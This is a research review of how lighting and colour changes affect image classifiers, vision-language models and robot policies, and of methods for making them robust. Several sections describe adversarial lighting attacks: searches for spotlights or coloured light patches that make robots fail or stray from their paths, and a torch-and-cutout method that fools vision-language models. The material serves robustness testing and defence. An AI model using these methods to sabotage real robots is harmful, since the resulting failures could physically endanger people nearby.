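The new design can also handle saturation and lightness, which helped more on real images. The researchers trained networks to find cancer in tissue slides from three hospitals and tested them on slides from another. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 28.9%, and the filter-rotating network had 28.8%. Making the network equivariant to saturation lowered the error to 16.1%, apparently because the hospitals' slides differed more in saturation than in hue. Adding equivariance to hue raised it to 19.1%. On some collections of ordinary photographs, the saturation version did worse than a standard network, with an error of 41.6% against 32.7% on Caltech-101. A designer therefore has to know which kind of shift to expect.

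Saturation and lightness have minimum and maximum values, unlike hue, which is circular. Raising a pixel's lightness by 0.25 from 0.90 takes it only to the maximum of 1, so lowering it by 0.25 again gives 0.75 instead of the original 0.90. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, solved this by turning the scale into a circle. Lightness rises from 0 to 1 along one half and falls back to 0 along the other, so every shift can be reversed exactly.

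They tested the circle on photographs of toys, training the networks in medium light. An ordinary ResNet-18 had an error rate of 37.7% in low light and 33.9% in bright light. The older design, which clips the values, did no better overall, at 34.8% and 36.4%. With the circle and the same number of steps as the older design, the error rate fell to 14.4% in low light but only to 31.5% in bright light. Using sixteen steps reduced the error rates to 11.1% and 24.3%.

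Yang and colleagues also say that their networks consistently beat data augmentation on photographs with altered saturation or lightness. Their results support this for lightness, where the best version of the design had lower errors than every augmentation method on all six datasets. But on Caltech-101 pictures with reduced saturation, AugMix had an error of 35.5%, compared with 40.0% for their best network. The best version also varied between datasets, so these comparisons slightly favour the design.

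### How CARROT works

CARROT (2026) applies the circle to robot control. Yang and colleagues, who also ran the jitter tests on robot policies described above, built it by replacing the part of Diffusion Policy that processes camera images and keeping the part that plans movements.

CARROT uses lightness only. It divides the circle into eight steps of 0.25 and makes one copy of each camera image for each step. A value that passes 1 turns back towards 0, so 1.10 becomes 0.90. The table shows how this process changes single pixels.

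| Pixel's lightness | +0 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +1.25 | +1.50 | +1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 (0.60 after darkening) | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0 (0.10 after darkening) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

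Darkening the picture by 0.25 lowers the first pixel from 0.60 to 0.35. Its eight copies contain the same values as before, shifted by one place, with the last value now at the front. The rest of the network preserves this pattern.

Each layer performs a group convolution, which combines the eight copies using weights that depend only on how far apart two copies are on the circle:

output at step a = Σ over r of (feature at step r) × (weight for a − r)

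If all the features move along by one place, so do the outputs. The normalisation layers calculate one mean and standard deviation over all eight copies, so the order of the copies does not matter. At the end, CARROT takes the largest of the eight values at each location, which does not depend on their order either. It then converts each map of features into a keypoint, a single position where the response is strongest on average. The planner therefore receives the same information about where the objects are before and after the change.

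The guarantee fails for the pixel with a lightness of 0.10. On the circle, a shift of −0.25 reflects it to 0.15, but darkening a real image clips it to 0. The table's last two rows have no values in common, so no reordering can match them. The proof covers only shifts by whole steps that keep every pixel between 0 and 1.

Yang and colleagues checked this by compressing the lightness of test images into the range from 0.25 to 0.75, so that a shift of 0.25 would not clip any values. CARROT's keypoints moved by at most 0.00005, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the ordinary policy's typically moved by 0.23. CARROT's keypoints did move when a shift fell between two steps, and they moved most when it fell halfway.

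### CARROT against jitter and enhancement

The simulated tests used the LIBERO tasks in normal light, with the whole image darkened by 0.25, and with the varied lighting of LIBERO-Plus. In the real tests, a robot arm had to put a cherry in a bowl, put a red beanbag but not a blue one in a tray, and wipe a red mark but not a green one off a whiteboard. The arm had ten trials per task under each lighting condition. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

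| Policy | Simulated, normal | Simulated, darkened | LIBERO-Plus lighting | Real robot, normal | Real robot, dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Diffusion Policy | 87.3 | 44.3 | 40.9 | 87 | 23 |
| With colour jitter | not reported | 55.1 | 51.3 | not tested | not tested |
| With the enhancer RetinexNet | 57.5 | 73.7 | 44.5 | not tested | not tested |
| With the enhancer Zero-DCE | 58.4 | 74.2 | 56.9 | 10 | 20 |
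| CARROT | 88.1 | 78.8 | 70.2 | 87 | 73 |

CARROT matched the ordinary policy in normal light and did better than every alternative when the light changed. On one group of tasks under LIBERO-Plus lighting, CARROT trained on 10 demonstrations beat the ordinary policy trained on 50. Extra demonstrations in normal light barely helped the ordinary policy in that test.

In normal light, Zero-DCE lowered the policy's success rate from 87.3% to 58.4% in simulation and from 87% to 10% on the real robot. With Zero-DCE, the policy did better in simulation on darkened images than on normal ones, presumably because Zero-DCE brightened the normal ones too much. However, the policy had learned from unenhanced images, and Yang and colleagues added Zero-DCE only for testing. Training the policy on enhanced images might have avoided much of the drop.

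Measurements of the keypoints support this explanation by showing that stable features are of limited use if they differ from the ones the policy learned to act on. Under the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus, the keypoints moved by an average of 0.215 in the ordinary policy, 0.107 with Zero-DCE and 0.090 in CARROT. The keypoints were nearly as stable with Zero-DCE as in CARROT, but the success rate with Zero-DCE was 13 points lower.

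The real robot's improvement, from 7 successes in 30 trials to 22, is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials, and the person judging success didn't know which policy was running. But Yang and colleagues trained each policy only once for these tests, and they switched off the cameras' automatic exposure, gain and white balance. Dimming the lamps lowered the average lightness by 27% at the fixed camera and 35% at the wrist. An ordinary camera would have corrected part of that, so the ordinary policy might have lost less in everyday use.

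The mistakes also differed between policies. In dim light, the ordinary policy usually moved to the correct object but failed to grasp it. Yang and colleagues also tested DP3, which receives object shapes from a depth camera but no colour. It put the cherry in the bowl in 9 of 10 trials in dim light, compared with CARROT's 7. On the two tasks that depend on colour, it succeeded in only 7 of 20 trials, compared with CARROT's 15, and often carried out the task on the wrong object. A version of DP3 with colour succeeded in 90% of all trials in normal light but only 43% in dim light.

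### Where the gain comes from

CARROT makes eight copies of each image, connects them with group convolutions, and pools the results. Yang and colleagues tested these steps separately on one group of tasks under the lighting conditions in LIBERO-Plus.

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 28.0 |
| Eight copies, pooled only during use | 42.1 |
| Trained on eight copies, no pooling | 57.1 |
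| Eight copies processed separately, then pooled | 62.3 |
| CARROT | 71.7 |

Processing the copies separately and then pooling them gives the same guarantee as group convolutions, and it accounts for 34 of the 44 points gained. Group convolutions add another 9 points, but success rates varied by 5 to 7 points between training runs, and there were only three runs of each version. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the gains come from the group convolutions.

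Histogram equalisation, a much simpler method, could also cancel a uniform change of lightness. It sets each pixel's brightness according to its rank in the image, and darkening every pixel by the same amount doesn't change the ranks unless some values clip. *GC-ART* (2026), a study of learned tone curves, found that equalisation was a strong competitor on small images with altered contrast and brightness. The study warns that this result may not carry over to real night scenes, where shadows, lamps and noise vary across the image. Yang and colleagues did not compare CARROT with a policy trained on equalised images, so it isn't clear how much of CARROT's advantage would remain.

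### Costs and gaps in the guarantee

Equivariant layers need more computation. With three hue rotations, a layer of 3×3 filters needs about four times as many multiplications for the same number of channels. The computation in CARROT's convolutions grows in proportion to the number of copies. Yang and colleagues make the layers narrower to keep the total number of weights the same. Planning a movement took only about 9% longer than with the ordinary policy, because the planner takes up most of that time.

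The modelled shift also only roughly matches the effect of dimmer light. CARROT assumes that darkening subtracts the same amount from every pixel, but a weaker lamp multiplies the light from every surface by the same factor. After gamma encoding, halving the light lowers a grey value of 0.80 to about 0.58 and one of 0.40 to about 0.29, so the paler surface loses twice as much. CARROT still did well in experiments on the real robot and under LIBERO-Plus lighting, although its guarantee did not apply to either.

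CARROT does not model the colour of the light, and its LIBERO-Plus scores do not isolate the effect of coloured lamps. An older approach comes closer to a solution. Lengyel and colleagues describe networks in which adding a constant to each colour channel of the input adds the same constants to the output. Under the von Kries rule, a new lamp colour adds a constant to each channel of the image's logarithm, so the logarithm can serve as the input. As with the logarithms in the first section, this works for sensor values but not for a finished photograph.

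## How badly can deliberately chosen lighting mislead a model?

Most of the tests so far measured average performance under lighting that nobody had chosen to cause failures. Someone who wants a robot to fail can search for the worst lighting, and a model with a high average may still perform terribly under it.

Suppose a robot always fails under 1% of possible spotlights and always succeeds under the rest, so its average success rate is 99%. A tester who tries 20 random spotlights has only an 18% chance of finding a harmful one. An attacker with a simulator can try 300, which raises the chance to 95% even when choosing at random. The attacker can then use the harmful spotlight every time, and the robot's success rate falls to 0%.

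Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured this difference for four vision-language-action models on LIBERO in *Eva-VLA*. They added one lamp to the simulated scene and used a search program to vary its position, width and brightness, but not its colour. The program searched for lighting that pushed the robot away from its usual movements or made it fail. The researchers excluded light so strong or weak that the camera would record almost nothing. The table gives success rates in per cent.

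| Model | Normal light | Random lamp | Worst lamp found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 62.0 | 37.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 74.0 | 52.0 |
| UniVLA | 92.7 | 87.5 | 65.5 |
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 88.0 |

UniVLA lost only 5 points under random lamps but 27 when the program chose the lamp, so a test with random lamps alone would have made it look fairly robust. π0.5, the strongest of the four models, lost only 8 points when the program chose the lamp. Further training on harmful lighting cut π0.5's failure rate under the worst lamp from 12.3% to 6.3%, but raised it in normal light from 4% to 5%.

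The worst case also depends on which lights the search can choose from. OpenVLA still succeeded in 37% of attempts under the worst lamp here, but it almost never succeeded in LIBERO-Plus, where nobody searched for the worst lighting but the light's colour also changed. π0.5's good result therefore doesn't show that it would work well under a coloured spotlight.

### Why lighting needs no access to the system

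An attacker can change the lighting by pointing a lamp at the scene, whereas altering a robot's image files or software requires breaking into the system first. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of threats to robot models, notes that physical interference in general requires no digital access. Passwords and encryption offer no protection against a change in lighting, because the camera works normally and records a scene that really does look different.

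Finding the most harmful light is harder. The search in *Eva-VLA* ran the model on up to 500 lamps for each kind of task, so an attacker would need a copy of the model or a similar one, though many robot models are free to download. The light must also work outside the simulator. According to *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), another survey, a physical attack has to keep working despite changes in viewing angle, distance and room lighting, the robot's own motion, and the camera's automatic exposure.

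### Lighting attacks on vision-language models

Two studies searched for lighting that misleads models that link images and text. *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to redraw each of 300 photographs, covering 30 kinds of object, as if three lamps were shining on it. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same photographs and models but added a small triangle of coloured light. In both studies, a search program adjusted the light to make the correct label less likely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

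| Task | Model | Original | Random relighting | Worst relighting found | Worst triangle found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | OpenCLIP | 97 | 71 | 46 | 29 |
| Naming the object | Meta-CLIP | 98 | 81 | 64 | 23 |
| Naming the object | EVA-CLIP | 98 | 93 | 84 | 36 |
| Naming the object | OpenAI CLIP | 93 | 67 | 51 | 11 |
| Answering questions | LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 | 26 |
| Answering questions | BLIP-2 | 63 | 48 | 38 | 6 |
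| Answering questions | InstructBLIP | 68 | 57 | 44 | 15 |

The triangle also made captions less accurate. Scores from GPT-4, which judged how well each caption matched its picture, fell by 16 to 28 points across six models.

For question answering and captioning, both teams ran their search on the image encoder alone, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers. They looked for light that misled the encoder, then gave the resulting pictures to complete models built on it. Many models share a few freely available encoders, so attackers may not need a copy of the model they are targeting.

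Some of these losses may not come from the lighting. The network that redrew the photographs could also change their content, and GPT-4o rated the originals 3.65 out of 4 for naturalness but the randomly relit pictures only 2.2 to 2.6. The triangle doesn't quite behave like light either, because software laid it over the photograph as a half-transparent patch. A dark blue patch of (0, 0, 0.5) darkens a white pixel from (1, 1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.75), whereas a real torch can only add light.

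Zhao and colleagues therefore also tried real light. They shone a torch through a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out onto everyday objects and filmed each scene for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. Under this light, models described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink and identified a backpack as a vase.

This shows that a cheap device can mislead these models, but not how often. For object naming, Zhao and colleagues give the share of video frames that misled a model, but only for individual examples. For captions and questions, they selected frames where the model's output was wrong. OpenAI's CLIP did worst in the digital test but was among the models that the real light misled less often, so the digital scores may be a poor guide to physical risk. They also designed each triangle using footage of the same scene from a fixed camera, whereas a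 robot's view would change as it moved. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Spotlights on a robot arm

Robots are a more demanding case because their mistakes have physical consequences. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* introduced FLARE in July 2026, a system that searches for spotlights that make a robot fail. FLARE tries a few hundred spotlights in a simulator and scores each by whether the task fails and how far the arm strays from its normal path. It uses these scores to choose which spotlights to try next. A search took 4 to 14 hours on one graphics card.

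The main target was SmolVLA, a small open vision-language-action model. On one group of LIBERO tasks, it succeeded in 81.2% of attempts in normal light, 15.4% under random spotlights and 0% under optimised ones. Random spotlights caused most of the drop, so a simple test with them would have exposed the weakness. On the same tasks, optimised spotlights reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 84.0% to 1.6%. On two other groups of tasks, they reduced it to about 11% and 10%.

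In one set of simulated runs, the arm strayed from its normal path by 29 centimetres on average and by as much as 88, which could be dangerous for a person standing nearby.

The researchers conclude that this weakness is general across the best current robot models. Two models are thin evidence for that, especially as OpenVLA dates from 2024, but the researchers also found the weakness in π0.5 when they moved to a real robot arm.

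### A defence that discards colour

The obvious defence is to train the robot on pictures with altered colours. The researchers widened the ordinary colour jitter in a popular robot-training program, varying hue, saturation and brightness as much as they could without making the pictures completely white or black. Training on these pictures restored most of SmolVLA's success under the spotlights.

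They then tested the robot on greyscale images. The table gives success rates in per cent on three groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Tasks | Ordinary training, colour | Ordinary training, greyscale | Broad jitter, colour | Broad jitter, greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layouts | 81.2 | 0.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Different objects | 89.4 | 10.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| Long tasks | 58.4 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 47.8 |

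With broad jitter, SmolVLA did as well without colour as with it. It didn't need colour for these tasks, since shape and position are usually enough to find the right object in LIBERO, but it may still have been able to use colour. Testing that requires a task in which the right answer depends on colour.

The researchers built one with a real arm and two cameras. In the two-ball task, the robot trained on 240 demonstrations and then had to pick up either a red ball or an otherwise identical blue one. In the one-ball task, colour didn't matter. The attacks used red, green or blue spotlights, and the cameras' automatic white balance stayed on. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column counts how often the robot grasped the wrong ball in 80 trials in normal light.

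| Model and training | One ball, normal | One ball, spotlight | Two balls, normal | Two balls, spotlight | Wrong ball, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, ordinary | 67.5 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 21.3 | 2 |
| SmolVLA, broad jitter | 77.5 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 37.5 | 37 |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 85.0 | 67.5 | 95.0 | 88.8 | 0 |
| π0.5, ordinary | 77.5 | 25.0 | 47.5 | 18.8 | 35 |
| π0.5, broad jitter | 77.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 | 47.5 | 38 |
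| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 80.0 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 55.0 | 39 |

Broad jitter protected SmolVLA in the one-ball task, but with two balls in normal light the model succeeded only 48.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% after ordinary training. It picked up the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, so it was choosing almost at random. A developer who tested it only on the one-ball task would have seen a clear improvement and missed this failure.

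The way jitter works can explain this. Moving every hue a third of the way round the colour circle turns a red ball green and a blue ball red. A ball that looks red is then the right answer to "pick up the red ball" in one training picture and to "pick up the blue ball" in another. The network could still have learned to compare the two hues, which stay the same distance apart, but it evidently didn't.

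Qi and Yang (2026) point out a similar risk in *RoboMP-DINOv2*. If training changes the colours of the whole image, a robot may learn to ignore an indicator light that should determine what it does. They recolour only selected objects, such as the one the robot has to move. Across seven simulated tasks with objects in new colours, their system succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 35.1% for the best alternative. This wouldn't help with the two balls, though, because recolouring them removes the difference the robot needs.

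### Keeping the hue fixed

ChromaGuard, the defence proposed in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, varies brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness during training but leaves hue unchanged, so a red ball may become dark, pale or blurred but stays red. After this training, SmolVLA succeeded in 95.0% of two-ball trials in normal light and 88.8% under attack.

In normal light, its gain over ordinary training came mostly from better grasping. Failures other than picking the wrong ball fell from 15 to 4, while wrong picks fell only from 2 to 0. Under attack, it picked the wrong ball twice in 80 trials.

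The researchers also tested versions of the method with parts removed, running 40 trials of each. Narrowing the range of brightness and saturation cut success under attack to 45.0%, and keeping brightness fixed cut it to 60.0%. Keeping saturation fixed left it almost unchanged at 87.5%. None of these versions picked up the wrong ball in normal light. These results support the idea that keeping hues fixed preserves the model's ability to use colour, while varying other properties widely makes it robust.

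Red and pink are a harder test because they differ mainly in saturation and brightness, which ChromaGuard varies. ChromaGuard still did best, with a success rate of 82.5% in normal light and 72.5% under attack, compared with 65.0% and 20.0% after ordinary training. This may be because changing the saturation of a whole picture leaves the pink object paler than the red one. However, all 11 of its failures under attack came from grasping the wrong colour.

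The results for π0.5 are much weaker. With two balls, ChromaGuard gave 51.3% in normal light and 55.0% under attack. It did protect the model against spotlights, since ordinary training gave only 18.8% under attack. But the results neither confirm nor refute the claim about colour, because after ordinary training the model already chose almost at random, with 38 right choices and 35 wrong ones, and so had little use of colour to preserve. The researchers suspect that π0.5's original training is the cause.

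The error margins are wide, reaching about 11 percentage points in the two-ball task and 15 in the one-ball task, which had half as many trials. SmolVLA's differences with two balls in normal light are too large to be chance, but the differences among the three π0.5 scores in normal light could easily be. The margins cover only variation between trials, so a second training run might give different results. The researchers didn't test lights that change over time or an attacker who adjusts them as the robot moves.

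### When the light itself is strongly coloured

ChromaGuard assumes that an object's hue stays the same when the light changes. A coloured lamp breaks this assumption. The table shows the hues of a red ball that reflects (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and a blue one that reflects (0.10, 0.10, 0.80), calculated by multiplying each by the colour of the light, as in the first section. Hues are given as angles on the colour circle, where red is 0° and blue is 240°.

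| Light | Red ball | Blue ball | Hues | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (1, 1, 1) | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0° and 240° | 120° |
| Red spotlight in a lit room (1, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.80, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.10, 0.03, 0.24 | 0° and 260° | 100° |
| Red spotlight in a dim room (1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.80, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.01, 0.08 | 0° and 313° | 47° |
| Pure red (1, 0, 0) | 0.80, 0, 0 | 0.10, 0, 0 | 0° and 0° | 0° |

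In a lit room, the blue ball still looks blue, which may be why ChromaGuard withstood coloured spotlights without training on changes of hue. Automatic white balance may also have removed some of the tint. In a dim room, the blue ball looks pinkish purple, and a robot could easily confuse it with a purple ball. Under pure red light, the two balls differ only in brightness, and a dark red ball could look exactly like the blue one.

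People have the same difficulty when light covers only a narrow part of the spectrum, because the reflected light then contains little information about the surface. Low-pressure sodium street lamps emit light of almost a single wavelength, and *Paradoxical impact of memory on color appearance of faces* reports that colour constancy fails under them. People still see shapes, shading and movement, but surfaces appear to differ only in lightness. In a demonstration described in *Exploring the Determinants of Color Perception Using #Thedress and Its Variants*, the apparent colour of a real blue dress changed as strongly coloured LEDs shifted around it.

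Less extreme lights can also hide a difference between surfaces. *Rethinking Colour Constancy* explains that two surfaces can match under one light and differ under another. A grey surface under green light, for example, can match surfaces that look quite different from it under neutral light. The paper concludes that perfect colour constancy is impossible in principle.

Building tolerance into the network, as Yang and colleagues did for lightness with CARROT, doesn't avoid this limit either. Adding scenes lit by coloured lamps to the training data could help a robot cope with moderate tints. Under light of a nearly pure colour, the robot would need to switch on a white lamp of its own, or recognise that it can't tell the objects apart and stop.

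## Have models learned to discount the light, or to ignore colour?

Models can learn either to discount the light or to ignore colour, depending on what their training requires. Networks trained to name surface colours under many lights learn to discount the light, while a robot policy trained with broad colour jitter can lose the ability to choose an object by its colour. For ordinary object recognisers and vision-language models, existing tests mostly can't show which of the two the models have learned.

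### Three explanations for stable performance

A model could recognise a mug equally well under a white lamp and an orange one for different reasons. It may estimate the lamp's colour and allow for it, which researchers call discounting the illuminant. It may ignore colour and rely on shape. It may also have trained on many images of objects under orange lamps, so the new picture resembles ones it learned from. These explanations predict different results in four tests.

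| Test | Discounts the light | Ignores colour | Trained on similar light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images | Accuracy falls if colour helps with the task | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy may fall, unless training included greyscale |
| Objects that differ only in colour | Tells them apart under old and new lights | Confuses them under every light | Tells them apart under familiar lights only |
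| Lights absent from training | Copes if the scene gives clues to the light | Copes with new colours of light | Does worse the less familiar the light |
| Classes never seen under varied light | Copes | Copes | Does worse than on other classes |

Objects that differ only in colour make the best test of whether a model uses colour, because a model that ignores it fails even in normal light. Greyscale images are less informative when shape is enough for the task. SmolVLA did equally well without colour, but only the two-ball task showed that it had largely stopped using colour.

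More than one explanation can be true of the same model. A network probably learns to discount the light from pictures taken under varied lighting. It may then discount lights similar to those it trained on but fail under unfamiliar ones.

A fifth test checks directly for discounting by changing the light on the background but not on the object. This should make a model get the object's colour wrong if it judges the light from the surroundings, but not if it ignores them.

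### A network that had to name surface colours

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, used a task that no network can solve by ignoring colour. They rendered a simple room with a ceiling lamp, six coloured patches on the back wall and one floating object. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and the surface colour of one of 1,600 Munsell chips, a standard set of paint samples. The network had to name the chip, and the object's shape was unrelated to the chip.

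The lighting used 279 natural spectra, 43 of them standard daylights and 236 measured in forests. The software calculated the light at 20 wavelengths and converted the result into the responses of the eye's three types of cone. The pictures therefore had none of the processing that a camera applies.

Flachot and colleagues rendered every chip under every light and set aside the pictures under 28 of the lights for testing. They trained a small network, DeepCC, on the other 401,600 pictures, and a network of the same design, Deep65, on as many pictures under a single standard daylight. They trained ten copies of each. On new pictures with the kind of lighting each network had trained on, DeepCC named 76% of the chips correctly and Deep65 named 86%. Random guessing would get 0.06% right.

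They then tested both networks under four new lights, all equally far from neutral. The yellow and blue lights lay on the line along which daylight varies. The red and green lights lay at right angles to it, outside the range of the training lights. Median accuracy across chips and lights was 80% for DeepCC and 0% for Deep65. When DeepCC was wrong, it usually chose a neighbouring chip. The two networks had the same design, so the difference came from the variety of light in training.

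To measure constancy, the researchers compared the error in the chosen colour with the shift that the light had caused:

constancy index = 1 − (colour error / colour shift caused by the light)

If a light shifts a chip's colour by 10 units and the network picks a chip 2 units from the right one, the index is 0.8. It is 1 for a perfect answer, 0 when the error is as large as the shift, and negative when the error is larger.

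They also changed the room to find out which clues the networks used. The table gives median accuracy in per cent, with median colour error in brackets, for DeepCC and the larger ResNet-50, which they trained on the same pictures.

| Scene | DeepCC | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal room | 80 (0) | 100 (0) |
| No coloured patches on the wall | 40 (3.3) | 100 (0) |
| Background lit by a different light | 0 (17.0) | 0 (16.5) |
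| No background | 0 (36.7) | 0 (57.1) |

Both networks failed when the background had the wrong light, as they would if they discounted the light. A cropped object in a mismatched room is also unfamiliar, which could cause errors, but unfamiliarity alone would not explain why DeepCC's errors grew with the difference between the two lights (a correlation of 0.59). DeepCC evidently got some of its information about the light from the wall patches, while ResNet-50 did not need them, perhaps because it used the walls.

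### Beyond a perfect von Kries correction

Flachot and colleagues compared DeepCC with the von Kries rule, which applies one gain per channel. Even with the true colour of the light, the rule had a median colour error of 2.9, compared with 0 for DeepCC. With the grey-world estimate of the light instead, the rule's error was 4.6.

A network can in principle do better than the rule of applying one set of gains to the whole picture. One set of gains can't be right for every surface, and it leaves out light that bounces off the walls onto the object. Flachot and colleagues conclude that correcting the whole picture for one light is not the best way to recover surface colour, even in a room with a single lamp.

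The comparison with von Kries favours DeepCC. DeepCC picks from a fixed list of chips, so its error is exactly 0 whenever it picks the right one. Neighbouring chips are typically about 7.5 units apart, so a von Kries result that is 2.9 units off would often be closest to the right chip too. A fairer test would round the von Kries result to the nearest chip. ResNet-50 and three other networks of different designs are better evidence, because their median accuracy was 100%.

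### Learning from the statistics of daylight

DeepCC's average constancy index was 0.96 under the yellow light and 0.82 under the red one. The other networks also did better under yellow and blue than under red and green. Natural light varies much more between yellow and blue than between red and green, and so did the training lights. People are also less likely to notice a change of light along the daylight line, which runs between yellow and blue, and this suggests they compensate for it better. Flachot and colleagues infer that experience of natural light is enough to produce this bias. If they are right, a network trained on lights that vary mainly between red and green should have the opposite bias.

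An index of 0.82 under a kind of light that was missing from training is hard to explain by familiarity alone, but the score was lower than under yellow light, which shows that familiarity also matters. The new lights were mild, shifting colours by about 10 units, little more than the distance between two neighbouring chips, so the result doesn't show how DeepCC would perform under a strong red spotlight.

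### Why object recognisers may learn something else

DeepCC had to recover the surface colour to get any answer right. An ImageNet classifier has to answer "mug" whether the mug is blue or brown, so its training does much less to encourage separating the surface's colour from the light's. Flachot and colleagues also note that cameras have presumably white-balanced the ImageNet photographs, which leaves less variation in the light to learn from. *Color Constancy Convolutional Autoencoder* (2019) notes that many networks that estimate the light's colour start from classifiers, even though classifiers benefit from ignoring that colour.

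Models can also learn to preserve colours without being trained to name them. Ernst, López and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy*, rendered 50 cubes that differed only in hue, under up to eight spotlights whose colours changed in every frame. Without labels, their network learned to give successive frames of the same cube similar features, while keeping the features of pictures in general different from one another. A simple classifier could then identify the cubes better from these features than from the raw pixels.

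A network trained with colour jitter instead of changing lamps did significantly worse. The jitter could shift a cube's hue by up to a fifth of the colour circle, although neighbouring cubes were only a fiftieth of the circle apart. The network was therefore trained to give matching features to recoloured copies that looked like different cubes, which gave it a reason to discard hue rather than discount the light, as training with changing lamps had encouraged it to do.

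The network trained under spotlights also kept some information about the light. A classifier could identify the spotlights' colours from the network's final features with more than 50% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing, though earlier layers held more of this information. The test lighting came from the same random process as the training lighting, so this experiment can't distinguish discounting the light from familiarity with it as well as the tests on DeepCC can.

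### What colour-jittered pretraining discards

Many vision models begin with contrastive pretraining, in which a network learns to give similar features to two altered copies of a photograph. If the copies differ in colour, this training rewards features that do not depend on colour. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, argue that such features suit broad categories but discard information that later tasks, such as telling apart species of bird or flower, may need.

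The most direct measurement of the loss of information used rotation. A classifier on top of an ordinary contrastive network correctly identified which of four orientations a picture had in 61.1% of cases. Adding rotation to the alterations used in pretraining reduced this to 43.3%. That is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, so training for invariance had weakened the information but not erased it.

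LooC, the remedy proposed by Xiao and colleagues, trains several sets of features on top of one shared network. In the colour-sensitive set, two copies of a photograph match only if they have had the same colour change, so the shared network has to retain information about colour even though another set learns to ignore it. When colour jitter was the only alteration treated this way, Xiao and colleagues report clear gains over ordinary pretraining in classifying birds, flowers and the 1,010 species in iNaturalist. Accuracy on 100 broader ImageNet classes hardly changed, at 81.1% compared with 81.0% for ordinary pretraining.

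Another of their results is more striking but is weaker evidence about colour. A classifier using only the fully invariant features identified 38.5% of the iNaturalist pictures, and adding the colour-sensitive features raised this to 42.9%. Adding texture-sensitive features instead raised it to 43.0%, even though training had made those features tolerant of colour changes. Most of the gain could therefore come from having more features of any kind.

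Colour jitter in pretraining thus worsens performance on categories that depend on colour, but probably only modestly at ordinary strengths. Xiao and colleagues used a hue setting of 0.1, half that of Ernst and colleagues. The robot in the two-ball task chose almost at random after much broader changes.

### Does tolerance carry over to other classes?

A model that discounts the light, or ignores colour, should do so for every object, whereas one that has only learned what particular objects look like under particular lights should fail on new pairings of object and light.

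Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021) tested this with real photographs in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*. They used a robot arm to photograph five kinds of object, including a stuffed dolphin, a metal basket and a cup, under five controlled lights. They trained ResNet-18 on some pairings of object and light and tested it on the rest. Every light appeared in training with at least one object, and the number of training pictures stayed the same throughout.

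The network did much worse on pairings of object and light that were missing from training. Across this dataset and three others, which varied position or viewing angle instead of light, accuracy fell by 20 to 70 points when training included the fewest pairings. On the lighting photographs, accuracy still fell by more than 10 points when each object had appeared under four of the five lights. This network had therefore not learned a general way of handling light. Penalising differences between its features for pictures of the same class raised accuracy on missing pairings by about 20%, and training for longer also helped.

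Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, looked at common and rare classes. They used handwritten Japanese characters, with 4,828 examples of the most common character and only 5 of the rarest. In separate experiments, they rotated every picture at random, changed the brightness of the background, or made the strokes thicker or thinner. They then measured how much such a change altered the classifier's answers:

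difference = average of Σ P(j | x) × log( P(j | x) / P(j | x′) )

P(j | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class j for picture x, and x′ is the altered picture. The sum runs over all classes. A fully invariant classifier scores 0. If a change moves the probabilities of two classes from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the score is 0.23.

For all three changes, the classifiers were less invariant on rarer characters. Showing the rare ones more often helped only partly, because it repeated the same few pictures. The pattern remained when every class had the same number of original characters and the common classes differed only in having more altered versions of them. Invariance therefore depended on how many variations of a class the network had seen.

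Zhou and colleagues did not test coloured lamps, and the brightness of a background is only loosely related to lighting. They ran a more relevant test on German traffic signs photographed in varied light and weather. They trained a second network to learn the variations found across the whole collection and apply them to the rare signs. With the best training method, this raised accuracy, averaged equally over classes, from 77.3% to 81.4%. The same approach brought no gain on a version of iNaturalist with 8,142 species.

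Both studies used fairly small networks and narrow datasets. Large pretrained networks may transfer tolerance to new lamp colours better, since those that Ibrahim and colleagues tested in 2022 lost only two or three points on average under colours missing from their further training. They may have lost so little because they ignored colour, or because their pretraining images included enough varied lighting.

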